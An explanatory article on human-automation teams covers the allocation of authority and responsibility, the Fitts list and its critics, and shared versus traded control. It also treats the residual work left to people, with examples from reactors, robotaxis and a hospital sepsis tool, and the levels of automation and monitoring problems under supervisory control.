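# The work automation leaves to people, and who has authority in human-automation teams

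## What a human-automation team is

A human-automation team consists of people and automated systems whose actions depend on each other as they do the same job. The members need not have equal standing, and in most teams the people give the orders. Much of what researchers know about these teams comes from cockpits and control rooms, where machines took over routine control early and people did the remaining work.

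In an invented example, an operator at a chemical plant keeps a reactor at 80 °C by adjusting a cooling valve by hand about sixty times in an eight-hour shift. The company then installs a controller that reads the temperature every second and moves the valve itself. On an ordinary day, the operator no longer touches the valve. The operator now chooses the target temperature, watches the trend on a screen and goes back to the valve when a sensor fails. Bainbridge (1983) called this arrangement "classic" in *Ironies of Automation*.

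The controller is automation in the usual sense. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, use a 1997 definition of automation as a machine's execution of a function that a person previously carried out. This definition is more useful if widened to functions that a person could carry out, because a new plant may have had its controller from the first day.

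### Authority, responsibility, ability and control

Having control means influencing a situation so that it develops as one wants. This requires a loop of perceiving the state of things, choosing an action, carrying it out and perceiving the result. Ability means having what the loop requires, including time, tools and staff as well as skill. Authority is the power to decide or act, including the power to overrule the other party. Responsibility means being answerable for the outcome, whether or not one had the authority to change it.

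When one person does a job alone, that person usually has all four, so nobody needs separate words for them. Automation can divide them. Suppose that the reactor also has a safety trip, a circuit that cuts the feed at 95 °C and locks the operator's panel for ten minutes. The main sensor drifts and reads 96 °C. The operator sees 82 °C on a second thermometer and knows that the alarm is false, but the trip has already cut the feed and locked the panel, and the batch spoils. The company holds the operator responsible for the loss because the operator signed for the batch at the start of the shift, even though the trip had the authority during those ten minutes.

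The trip cannot be held responsible for anything. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) points out that only people are responsible for consequences, and that only people decide how much authority to delegate to a machine. The engineers who chose the ten minutes gave the locked panel its authority. When a machine has authority, it is worth asking who gave it that authority and whether that person will also be responsible for the result.

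As a rule of thumb, designers should give nobody more responsibility than their authority covers, and no party, human or machine, more authority than its ability covers. The reactor does not follow the first part of this rule. The company could fix this by giving the operator an override or by making the engineers answerable for false trips. Because authority should not exceed ability, the override is the better fix only if an operator at three in the morning can tell a false alarm from a true one before the reactor overheats.

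The second half of the rule is also broken, sometimes on purpose. Around 2011, European researchers built prototype cars that could take over in an emergency when the driver had no time to react. The driver could still override the car, because the law required it. Engineers often defend such arrangements by saying that the human must have final authority over the automation. The engineers Inagaki and Sheridan argue that whether this maxim is correct depends on the context, since human capabilities are limited and authority is tied to responsibility.

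Authority also has two layers: the authority to act, here to move the valve, and the authority to change who acts, here to switch the controller on or off. The second layer matters most when something goes wrong, so a description of a team is incomplete without it. The reactor operator has this second authority at all times except during a trip. The controller never has it, and can only sound an alarm and signal that it needs help.

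### The Fitts list

The first systematic answer to how a designer should decide which functions go to the machine came from air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report by ten psychologists for the American board that planned air navigation, compared what people and machines each did better. Its eleven statements became known as the Fitts list, after the editor, Paul Fitts, and later as MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"). Each column below is a separate list, so items in the same row do not correspond.

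| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it fully |
| Storing much information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
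| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Some of the entries rested on measurements. Experimenters had blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then uncovered their instruments and timed how long they took to begin a correcting movement. The average was 1.55 seconds, far longer than an autopilot needs. The psychologists said that other entries were little better than informed opinion. They also wrote of "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. They were right to warn of this, because storing large amounts of information for years and finding the relevant item again is no longer a human speciality.

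Taken literally, the list is a method for assigning each function to whichever performs it better, the human or the machine. This seems sensible for the reactor. The controller operates the valve because it is faster and steadier, while the operator makes the judgments.

But the two functions were never separate. Suppose scale slowly builds up in the cooling pipe. An operator working by hand has to open the valve a little wider each day to hold 80 °C, and notices the change. The controller also opens the valve wider each day, but the screen shows a flat line at 80 °C until the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to climb. By automating the routine adjustments, the company has removed some of the experience that the operator's judgment came from. A screen that also plots the valve position would restore part of it, but the comparison of strengths gives the designer no reason to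 build one.

The list also omits coordination. Suppose an operator makes sixty adjustments by hand in an eight-hour shift, and each takes a minute. The list implies that automation frees that hour. But the operator now has to check the controller every half hour, at two minutes a time, which takes 32 minutes. Six alarms at three minutes each take another 18. The new work takes 50 minutes, so automation saves only 10. These figures are made up, and a good controller would save more, but comparing how well a person and a machine move a valve leaves out the new work entirely. The operator also cannot spread the alarms evenly over the shift, because they come when the plant is disturbed and there is already plenty to do.

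In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) attacked the list mainly on the grounds that a machine does not simply take a person's place. They argued that automation transforms the work and that people adapt their skills and routines to it. They wanted designers to stop asking who does what and ask how people and machines can work well together. Bradshaw and colleagues made the same objection in structural terms, arguing that automating a subtask creates new dependences between the parties, which someone has to manage. More recently, *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objected to the comparison itself, because measuring people against machines invites attempts to make people perform as reliably as machines.

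De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a theory that explains which functions end up automated, and deny that its purpose is to guide engineering decisions. Read that way, the list captures the main regularity, which is that companies automate a function when the machine outperforms the person. They concede that the list leaves out motivation, learning, cost and much else, and that it has no entry for tasks that people and machines do equally well or equally badly. They also note that a 1997 review found the list and its variants still the most widely used technique among practitioners, and that the finer models proposed since then tend to work only in narrow settings.

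This seems right within its limits, but accepting it means conceding the main point to the critics. Someone designing a team needs guidance on the engineering decision, which a theory of why companies automate does not provide.

It would be unfair to blame all of this on the 1951 report. Later readers mostly remembered its two columns, but it also contains several of the objections that followed. Fitts and colleagues expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some of their manual skill. They judged that people are generally poor monitors, and that a person who must take over in an emergency has to know the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it. They therefore proposed that machines monitor people instead, with equipment that would make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. This would give the machine the authority to stop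 the controller.

Researchers now treat the division of labour as a choice among whole arrangements, each with its own drawbacks. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a 2019 review which concluded that allocating functions is fundamentally an exploration of such trade-offs. The 2024 paper adds job design and trust to the factors a designer must weigh. The allocation may also change during the job, with a task passing from the machine to the person within minutes.

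### Sharing control and trading it

When a person and a computer can both do a task, they can do it together or take turns. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, introduced the terms still used for these two arrangements. The person and computer share control when they work on the task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times.

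A driver and a modern car can share control and trade it at the same time. De Winter and colleagues describe a driver whose steering wheel applies gentle guiding forces while adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the car ahead. Driver and car share the steering, since both push on the wheel, and they trade control of the speed, since the cruise control runs it until the driver takes over. The distinction therefore applies to each task rather than to the whole car. The car can also start the trade, as when an emergency braking system takes control of the brakes without the driver's permission.

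In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) define shared control as a person and a machine acting together in the same loop of perception and action, on a task that either could perform alone under ideal conditions. A collision warning doesn't qualify because it only informs the driver, who still has to brake. The computer that stabilises an aerodynamically unstable fighter jet doesn't qualify either. It works at the same time as the pilot, but on a different task, since no pilot could do the computer's part. Many writers blur the term by using it for any setup in which an imperfect machine needs a person nearby. Hagenow (2026), in a survey of recent robotics research, describes shared control less strictly than Abbink and colleagues, as a class of methods that combine the actions of a person and an intelligent robot towards shared goals.

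Sharing and trading describe only the timing of work between person and machine. The main ways of running a team differ in who sets the goals and who can overrule whom. Supervisory control puts the person above the machine. Ferrell and Sheridan introduced it in 1967 for remote robots, and later writers divided it into levels of automation. Under equal authority, neither party ranks above the other.

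| Arrangement | Who sets the goals | Who acts | Who can stop whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory control | The person | The machine runs the control loop; the person steps in when needed | The person can stop the machine; the machine can stop the person only where designers built in a limit |
| Shared control | Usually the person | Both at the same time, and their inputs combine | Each can push against the other; the design settles whose input weighs more |
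| Equal authority | Either may propose | Either may start an action | Either may refuse, and neither prevails by rank |

Real teams combine arrangements from different rows of the table. The reactor runs under supervisory control, and the operator and controller trade control of the valve whenever a sensor fails. During the ten minutes of a trip, however, the machine's commands take precedence over the operator's.

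### Operating margin

Whether traded control works depends largely on how much time the person has to take over. Abbink and colleagues allow that it may be the better choice when the person has enough time to get back into the loop and respond adequately, because until then the person can safely attend to something else.

The operating margin is the time, staff, attention or other resource the team has left before it can no longer keep up. Someone who has twenty minutes to catch a train and needs twelve to walk to the station has a margin of eight minutes. Going back for a forgotten key takes five minutes and leaves three. A second five-minute delay makes the traveller miss the train, although neither delay would have done so alone.

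If the reactor's cooling fails and the temperature rises by one degree a minute, it takes 15 minutes to go from 80 °C to the trip at 95 °C. An operator who needs nine minutes to notice the fault, find the cause and open a backup line has six minutes to spare. If the company then decides that automation has made the job easy and assigns the operator a second reactor, a problem there that takes five minutes to fix cuts the margin to one minute. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a general form of this, the "law of stretched systems", under which organisations use an improvement to demand more or faster work until the system again runs at its capacity.

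A designer who starts from these terms first lists the work that automation leaves to people. The designer then chooses among supervisory control, shared control and equal authority, and settles who prevails when the parties disagree. Next, the designer decides how much time a person needs to take a task back and who checks the machine's output. These last two decisions determine how many people are needed and how much capacity to keep in reserve.

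## Listing the work that automation leaves to people

A designer who automates a plant decides what the machine will do, and the operator usually gets whatever is left over. Bainbridge built her 1983 argument on this, using process plants and flight decks as examples. In her account, the designer sees the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so tries to automate as much of the job as possible. But the designer can automate a task only after working out exactly how to do it. The operator is left with the rest, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Since nobody chose these tasks, nobody has given much thought to the displays, training and time they require.

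The leftover tasks also tend to be hard. Bainbridge's operators, like the one at the reactor, watch the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call a more experienced colleague. Taking over requires enough manual skill to steady the process and enough knowledge to find the fault, while the plant is behaving unusually. Bainbridge concluded that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by removing the easy parts that kept the operator in practice. She also concluded that the systems that least often need a person may need the most spending on training. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

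Bainbridge supported many of these steps with experiments, but she had no count of leftover tasks from any plant. The word "arbitrary" is also too strong for some designs, because a designer can deliberately leave a task to a person. To do that, the designer needs a list of the remaining work while the design can still change.

### Why work remains

Some work remains because nobody foresaw a particular case. Bainbridge noted that operating procedures cannot cover every possibility, so operators have to fill the gaps. For example, a robotaxi (a self-driving taxi) might come to a street where a film crew has put up false road signs.

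Other functions are not worth automating. Suppose a technician takes three hours to start a boiler by hand, at $50 an hour, and an automatic start-up system would cost $20,000. The system would pay for itself after about 133 starts. A plant that starts the boiler every day would recover the money in under five months, while a plant that starts it twice a year would take 67 years. This is one reason a plant may run and shut down automatically but still need people to start it.

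Breakdowns create work even when the designer foresaw every case, because someone has to replace a failed sensor. Sometimes the public wants a person to do the job. Bainbridge expected people to reject high-risk systems that had no human component.

The list is more useful if it gives the reason for each task, because the reason suggests what would make the task unnecessary. A software update may deal with false road signs, but it will not make passengers comfortable in an aircraft without a pilot.

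### Kinds of residual work

Monitoring and taking over are only part of what people do around a machine. A fuller classification has seven kinds of work:

- Setting goals and limits: a plant manager chooses a reactor's target temperature and the temperature at which it must stop.
- Preparing inputs and surroundings: a farmer clears stones from a field before a robot weeds it.
- Monitoring: an operator watches a trend on a screen for signs of a fault.
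- Answering the machine's requests: a delivery robot stops at a building site and signals for help, and a distant worker tells it which side to pass.
- Taking over: a pilot flies by hand after the autopilot disconnects.
- Repairing and recovering: a warehouse worker frees a jammed robot and sorts the parcels it dropped.
- Explaining results to others: a nurse tells a doctor why a program flagged a patient.

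Designers easily overlook preparation, because it is over before the machine starts. *The ironies of human factors* describes a 1996 study of heart operations at a hospital that had installed new patient-monitoring equipment. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled every channel, zeroed the sensors and called up the right window on the screen. Without this work, the anaesthetic team could not have followed rapid changes in blood pressure. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although someone had to set it up again for every patient.

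### Making the inventory

The designer can start by listing the tasks people do in each of the system's modes (start-up, normal running, abnormal running and shutdown) under each of the seven kinds of work. Some of these 28 combinations will have no tasks. For each task, the designer notes who does it, how often, how long it takes and why it is still left to people.

The table below contains part of such a list for an invented robotaxi service.

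| Mode | Work for people | Kind | Why it remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Decide in which streets and weather the cars may drive | Setting goals and limits | The public wants a person to decide |
| Start-up | Wipe the sensors and unplug the chargers | Preparing inputs and surroundings | Not worth automating |
| Normal | Watch a map of the fleet for cars that have stopped | Monitoring | Breakdowns |
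| Normal | Tell a car whether it may pass a lorry that blocks the lane | Answering requests | Unforeseen cases |
| Abnormal | Drive a confused car out of a fire engine's way | Taking over | Unforeseen cases |
| Abnormal | Tow a stranded car and find its passenger another ride | Repairing and recovering | Breakdowns |
| Abnormal | Tell the police what happened in a collision | Explaining results | The public wants a person to answer |
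| Shutdown | Clean the cabin at the depot and collect lost property | Repairing and recovering | Not worth automating |
| Shutdown | Fetch cars that could not drive back to the depot | Repairing and recovering | Breakdowns |

Real automated services leave similar work to people. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a contractor from the San Francisco depots of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Much of the contractor's job was cleaning up after passengers. Reist also mentions that Waymo cars caused gridlock in the city on 4 July 2026, and that the mayor then asked members of Congress for regulation.

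Adding times to the list can change which tasks look important. Suppose the invented service has 100 cars, and staff clean each one twice a day for 12 minutes, which takes 40 hours. The cars send 300 requests a day at one minute each, which takes five hours. Two cars need a tow, and each tow occupies two people for an hour and a half, which adds six hours. A company that counted only the people who answer requests would count five of the 51 hours, or about a tenth of the work. Total hours don't show how urgent each task is, since a stranded car may block a street while a dirty one can wait in the depot. They also don't determine how many remote assistants the service needs, because requests arrive unevenly.

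A published classification can help to find entries missing from the list. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 sources into six categories with 21 subcategories. In a later test, 412 of 448 further requirements fitted the scheme. The categories cover matters such as sharing information, assigning control and recovering from failures, so they are a good check on the work that people do while the robot is running. But the scheme includes only requirements that support coordinated roles, shared responsibility or joint decisions, so a designer who relied on it could easily miss other work, such as vacuuming a parked car.

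The next step is to compare the list with the incident log and add any work that an event required but the list omits. Logs are biased towards failures, because people write reports when something goes wrong. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) examined this problem for NASA. NASA's reporting system had 14 categories for the type of anomaly but only four for what an air traffic controller did about it. Holbrook and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced tower controllers, all of whom had filed incident reports. The controllers described adapting to small disturbances as "what they get paid to do", and none said that their reports had concentrated on what they did well.

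Nine of the same 12 controllers said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that no policy or procedure spelled out, and seven of those nine said they did so at least daily. These estimates come from a small group who had just attended a presentation on resilience, so the exact frequencies deserve little weight. Still, most of these decisions probably never reached a report, which suggests that a log can leave out much of the work controllers do.

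The designer therefore also has to watch people at work. Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, as procedures describe it, from work as done. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, of which only 12.4 percent fully kept to the height and route of the published arrival procedure. The analysis did not establish why the others departed from it. Some may have been avoiding storms, so the figure shows that the procedure describes the work poorly, but not that the pilots were improving on it.

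Recordings can show where people do something, though not why. Pilots must test the rudder and other control surfaces before take-off, but the procedure lets them choose when. Holbrook and colleagues traced 980 departures from Barcelona and found that 478 crews made the test at the same turn, where aircraft join the taxiway beside the runway. Perhaps the crews waited until they could see the queue and judge how long they had. Someone would have to ask them to be sure, so an inventory needs interviews as well as recorded data.

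### What people do around a machine in a hospital

Some residual work is so ordinary that even the people who do it would leave it off a list. *Gaps in the continuity of care and progress on patient safety* (Cook, Render and Woods, 2000) defines a gap as any discontinuity in care. For example, a plan for a patient may lose coherence when the shift changes, or information may go missing when the patient moves to another hospital. Cook and colleagues argued that staff foresee, notice and bridge most gaps before harm results. This is so much a part of their technical work that neither they nor outsiders recognise it as a separate activity.

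The article is a commentary that discusses two notorious accidents and does not measure how often staff bridge gaps. Its claim that gaps rarely produce accidents is plausible, but investigators usually look for gaps only after an accident, and few people count them when nothing has gone wrong. Cook and colleagues also wrote that little was known about how staff deal with the new gaps that appear when a system changes.

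Duke University's hospital later went through such a change when it introduced Sepsis Watch, a program that predicts which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection that is treatable but hard to diagnose early. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) gives the developers' account of the project. For *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins spent two years, according to PS News (2023), studying what happened around the program. They found that the rapid response nurses did most of the "repair work", the researchers' term for mending the working relationships and routines that the new tool had disrupted.

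Much of the disruption came from nurses now phoning doctors to pass on a program's warnings. This upset the usual hierarchy, and some doctors resented it. The nurses learned to time their calls to suit the doctors' schedules. HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* reports that they also discussed several patients in one call to avoid seeming to interrupt repeatedly, and that the effort took an emotional toll on them.

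Doctors also wanted to know why the program had flagged a patient. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm" (*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*). She was expected to explain the results but hadn't been given the means to do it. An inventory of the work left to people that included explaining results could have exposed this problem early. The developers could then have given the nurses something to tell the doctors, or answered the doctors' questions directly.

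This qualitative study of one hospital system gives good grounds for believing that the work existed and that nurses did most of it, but it cannot show how many hours the work took or whether patients did better because of it. Elish also co-authored the developers' 2019 paper, so she was not a complete outsider. That seems a minor worry, since developers have little reason to exaggerate how much unplanned work their tool created.

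### Whether an intervention prevented an accident

Once observers record what people do, they can count it, and it is easy to draw large conclusions from the counts. One figure from aviation is that crews have to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of flights. Holbrook and colleagues took this figure from the FAA's *OUFPMS Report*, which was written by a working group of the American aviation regulator and the industry. The report drew on accident and incident reports and on audits in which trained observers watch crews on ordinary flights.

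A NASA team later used the figure in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article for ALPA, an airline pilots' union that campaigns against smaller crews. The team reported about 629,000 successful jet flights worldwide for every accident from 2007 to 2016. It concluded that pilots had "intervened to keep flights safe" more than 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributed. The article does not show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Twenty percent of 629,000 is 125,800. Holbrook and colleagues mention that analysts implicate human error in up to 80 percent of accidents, and dividing 125,800 by 0.8 gives 157,250.

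The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every intervention kept a flight safe. To count the accidents the crews prevented, one would need to know how many of the malfunctions would have ended in an accident if nobody had acted.

| Share of malfunctions that would have become accidents | Accidents prevented for each one that happened |
|---|---|
| All | 125,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 126 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1.3 |

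Observers in the cockpit would record the same number of interventions in all three cases. The first row is hard to believe, because it means that one flight in five would crash without the crew's help. We can't tell from the 20 percent figure which of the other two rows is correct.

The ratio also compares unlike things, because it includes every intervention, even those that made no difference, but only those human errors that were followed by an accident. Some interventions may even have made matters worse. Holbrook and colleagues warn against judging actions by their outcomes, and point out that abandoning a take-off is not always safer than continuing. Designers also leave some malfunctions to the crew because they know a crew will be there. A count of interventions is therefore useful in an inventory because it shows how much work pilots do now, but it does not show that a machine could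 not do the same work.

People who want to remove the pilot make the opposite mistake. Holbrook and colleagues discuss Uber's plan for flying taxis, in which the company treated pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that full autonomy was the safest state to aim for. Uber ignored the accidents that pilots prevent. Based on the middle row of the table, removing the crew would avoid at most 0.8 accidents in 629,000 flights but add about 126, unless the machine handled the malfunctions itself.

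Flight recordings offer a better, though still partial, test. Holbrook and colleagues trained a program on 500 flights that were going too fast at 1,000 feet on the approach and 500 that were not. The program estimated, moment by moment, how likely a flight was to end up too fast. They then looked among the flights that were not too fast for cases where the estimate rose and fell again. In one, it dropped sharply after the pilot selected a lower speed. In another, it dropped after the pilot slowed the descent. The estimate gives some idea of what would have happened otherwise, which a count of interventions does not. But excessive speed at 1,000 feet is far less serious than an accident, and two examples are too few to show how often pilots prevent it. A more direct test would replay real malfunctions in a simulator without the crew's response and count how many end badly.

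### Hidden work and the claim that it is temporary

Customers see little of the work that automation leaves to people, and companies have some reason to keep it that way. Reist points out that Waymo markets its service as fully automated, although the person she interviewed cleaned its cars as a contractor. She accuses the company of poor labour practices. Her outlet is openly hostile to Waymo and her source is anonymous, so the interview is good evidence that the work exists but weak evidence of usual working conditions.

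Residual work can be well paid. Bainbridge described plant operators who insisted on high wages after automation reduced their job to monitoring, because the pay was the last sign of their former status. Depot cleaners have no such status to defend, and a contractor's staff may find it harder to bargain with the company whose cars they clean. The nurses at Duke had professional standing, yet Elish and Watkins found that others often overlooked and undervalued their repair work. Pay probably depends more on who does the work and who notices it than on how necessary it is to the system.

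Some of this work may be temporary. Doctors may get used to the nurses' calls, and engineers may train the cars to handle one street after another. But unforeseen cases will keep arising while a service expands into new cities, and breakdowns will continue for as long as there are machines.

Low pay can keep a task not worth automating, so people go on doing it. If a cleaning machine costs $90,000 a year and replaces two cleaners who cost $40,000 each, the company saves $10,000 by keeping the cleaners. If they cost $50,000 each, it saves $10,000 by buying the machine. A designer who expects a task to disappear should therefore write down what would have to change first, and who will do the task until then.

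## Supervisory control: the person directs and watches

Supervisory control puts a person in charge of a machine that runs the control loop itself. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a primer for the US Army's air-defence branch, trace the idea to Sheridan's interest in space flight, where radio signals can take minutes or hours to arrive. Suppose a rover on another planet moves at 5 centimetres a second and a signal takes ten minutes each way. By the time a picture reaches Earth and a command comes back, the rover has travelled 60 metres. That is too late to steer it round a rock, so a person on Earth can tell the rover where to go and leave the steering to an onboard computer.

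### One batch through the loop

Sheridan gives the supervisor five functions: planning, instructing the computer (which he called teaching), monitoring, intervening and learning. The operator of the invented reactor performs all five during a single batch.

The operator plans to hold the reactor at 80 °C for six hours and to treat a cooling valve more than 70 percent open as a sign of trouble. The operator instructs the computer by typing in the target temperature and the valve limit, then monitors the process by checking the trend every half hour. Four hours in, the valve reaches 72 percent and an alarm sounds. The operator suspects scale in the cooling pipe and intervenes by opening the backup line and giving the controller a lower feed rate. After the batch, the operator compares the valve record with last month's, learns how fast the scale builds up, and plans to have the pipe cleaned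 after every tenth batch.

Sheridan described these functions as three nested loops. In the innermost loop, monitoring repeats every half hour. In the middle loop, an intervention leads back to instructing, because the controller needs new settings. In the outer loop, learning leads back to planning the next batch. A company can break the outer loop without noticing if it rotates its operators so that nobody runs the same reactor twice in a month. Each batch still gets its checks, but nobody works with one reactor long enough to see the scale building up.

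In an account for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Sheridan listed diagnosis separately, for a total of six functions. This helps anyone who has to time the work, because finding out why the valve is at 72 percent may take longer than opening the backup line.

### Levels and stages of automation

The person may leave more or less of the work to the machine. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for this in their 1978 report on undersea vehicles. Hawley and colleagues give a 1992 version of it. The right-hand column below is not part of the original scale.

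| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the possible actions | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer acts |
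| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The computer acts |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The computer acts |

A machine may do a great deal in one part of a job and nothing in another, so one number cannot describe how automated it is. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A navigation app, for example, collects traffic reports and estimates travel times without the driver's help. It then suggests a route, which the driver may ignore, and does none of the driving.

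Engineers don't always keep the stages apart. In *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), a chapter in a National Academies workshop proceedings, the engineering professor Mary Cummings complained that her students take the levels literally. If they hear of a level five, they set out to design a level-five system, although a single mission may need several levels for different tasks and phases of flight.

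### Approval and veto

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the person is too slow to respond. Suppose the reactor's controller detects a runaway reaction, proposes to dump the batch into a cold tank, and waits 10 seconds for an answer. The operator needs 20 seconds to read the trend and decide. At level 5 the controller needs approval, so it does nothing and the reactor goes on heating. At level 6 the operator has only a veto, so the controller dumps the batch after 10 seconds, even if the reading came from a faulty sensor.

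The operator decides nothing in either case. The operator has formal authority but cannot use it, so whoever chose the default effectively made the decision. A 30-second window would give the operator ten seconds to spare, and both designs would then produce the same result as long as someone was at the panel.

When the window is too short for the person to respond, the better default depends on how often the machine is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the controller makes 100 proposals and 95 are correct. If each proposal needs approval, the plant misses 95 necessary actions, whereas if the person can only veto, it carries out five wrong ones. The veto is better unless a wrong action does more than 19 times as much harm as a missed one. Dumping a good batch might cost $20,000 and an overheated reactor $500,000, so the veto is clearly better here. For a weapon that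 might shoot down a friendly aircraft, approval could easily be the better default.

### Where supervisory control works well

Supervisory control suits work that the designer can specify in advance. Hawley and colleagues explain this using Rasmussen's three kinds of operator behaviour. Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious control, like keeping a car in its lane. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored rule, such as opening the backup line when the valve passes 70 percent. Knowledge-based behaviour is problem-solving when no rule fits. Under supervisory control, the machine does most of the skill-based work and applies many of the rules, while the person solves the problems that no rule fits.

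Failures should also develop slowly compared with how often the person looks. Suppose the reactor's alarm is broken and the operator depends on the half-hourly check. After seeing a fault, the operator needs seven minutes to find the cause and open the backup line. If a cooling failure raises the temperature by a degree a minute, the reactor trips after 15 minutes, so the operator has to look within the first eight. The check will fall in that window in only about a quarter of failures. If the temperature rose by a degree every four minutes instead, the operator would have an hour before the trip, and the half-hourly check would always come in time.

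Slow, predictable work also frees the person between checks to look after other machines, which is often why companies choose this arrangement.

However, supervisory control is least suited to unexpected events, which are the reason the person is there. Cummings described a limited experiment with an army drone in which supervisory control helped under normal conditions but could slow things down in a simulated accident. Even then it did no worse than manual control, so the experiment gives little reason to return to flying by hand. It suggests that a supervisor needs extra support once a situation stops being routine.

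### Why monitoring is the weak point

Monitoring is hard because there is so little to do. Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Designers sometimes respond by making operators keep a log, but an operator can write down a temperature without thinking about what it means.

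A reliable machine also gives people good reason to stop checking it. Suppose the controller misreads its sensor once in 10,000 readings, and the operator takes 30 seconds to compare a reading with a second thermometer. Finding one error takes an average of 83 hours of checking. If engineers cut the error rate to a tenth, it takes 833 hours, or more than 20 working weeks. An operator who skips a single check will almost certainly miss nothing. Unwarranted dependence on a machine, which researchers call overreliance, can therefore develop through a series of sensible decisions, even though the term sounds like a fault of character.

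Hawley and colleagues conclude that a more reliable machine does more harm when it fails. People who have seen a machine fail are slow to trust it again and may stop using it, so making it less reliable would not help. Training can help by teaching operators how often the machine fails, why, and in which conditions, so that they know when a check is worth the time.

Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the machine is in one mode while it is in another. It can happen even to an operator who is paying full attention. Suppose typing "5" into the reactor's controller raises the target by five degrees in one mode, but raises the temperature by five degrees every minute in a second mode. An operator who types "5" at 80 °C, not realizing the controller is in the second mode, has three minutes before the trip cuts the feed. Looking at the screen more often won't help much if the only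 sign of the mode is a small letter in the corner.

Supervisors also have less information than people who do the task themselves. Someone turning a valve by hand knows what command they just gave, while a supervisor usually sees only the result. In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) tested whether letting supervisors see or feel the operator's command would help. Ten participants watched a cursor follow one of three moving targets and had to say which one a hidden operator was tracking with a joystick. They were right 86.6 percent of the time from the screen alone, 84.7 percent when they could also see a joystick moving with the operator's, and 88.3 percent when they rested a hand on it.

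Only the difference between seeing the joystick and feeling it was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that feeling the command is better than having no command. The operator also tracked the target less accurately in the two conditions with a joystick, which may have hidden some of the benefit. Still, several participants said they ignored the moving joystick or found it distracting. A designer who adds the valve position to the reactor operator's screen should test whether the operator looks at it.

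Drivers may differ from plant operators. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that only some earlier studies of partly automated cars found that drivers look away from the road much more often.

### More automation in normal running and in failure

If people monitor less well as machines do more, the effect should appear when the machine fails. Onnasch and colleagues tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a design as more automated if it had a higher level of automation within a stage or extended automation to a later stage.

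For each experiment, they ranked the designs by degree of automation and by how well people did, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 when the rankings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With three designs, there are three pairs to compare. If more automation goes with better performance in two pairs and worse in the third, tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33.

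| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. More automation was associated with better results in normal operation and worse results after a breakdown. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and results varied sharply between experiments. In two of them, more automation made people feel busier.

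The harm was greatest when the automation went beyond analysing information and chose the action. In the six experiments that compared designs on either side of this boundary, tau was +0.68 in normal running and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. The explanation is plausible, but the −0.90 is uncertain because it seems to come from only two of the six experiments, with values of −0.82 and −1.

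The whole analysis also uses ranks, so it shows the direction of the effects but not their size. A recovery that takes one second longer can count as much as one that takes a minute longer. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, although the few experiments with experts showed no clear difference.

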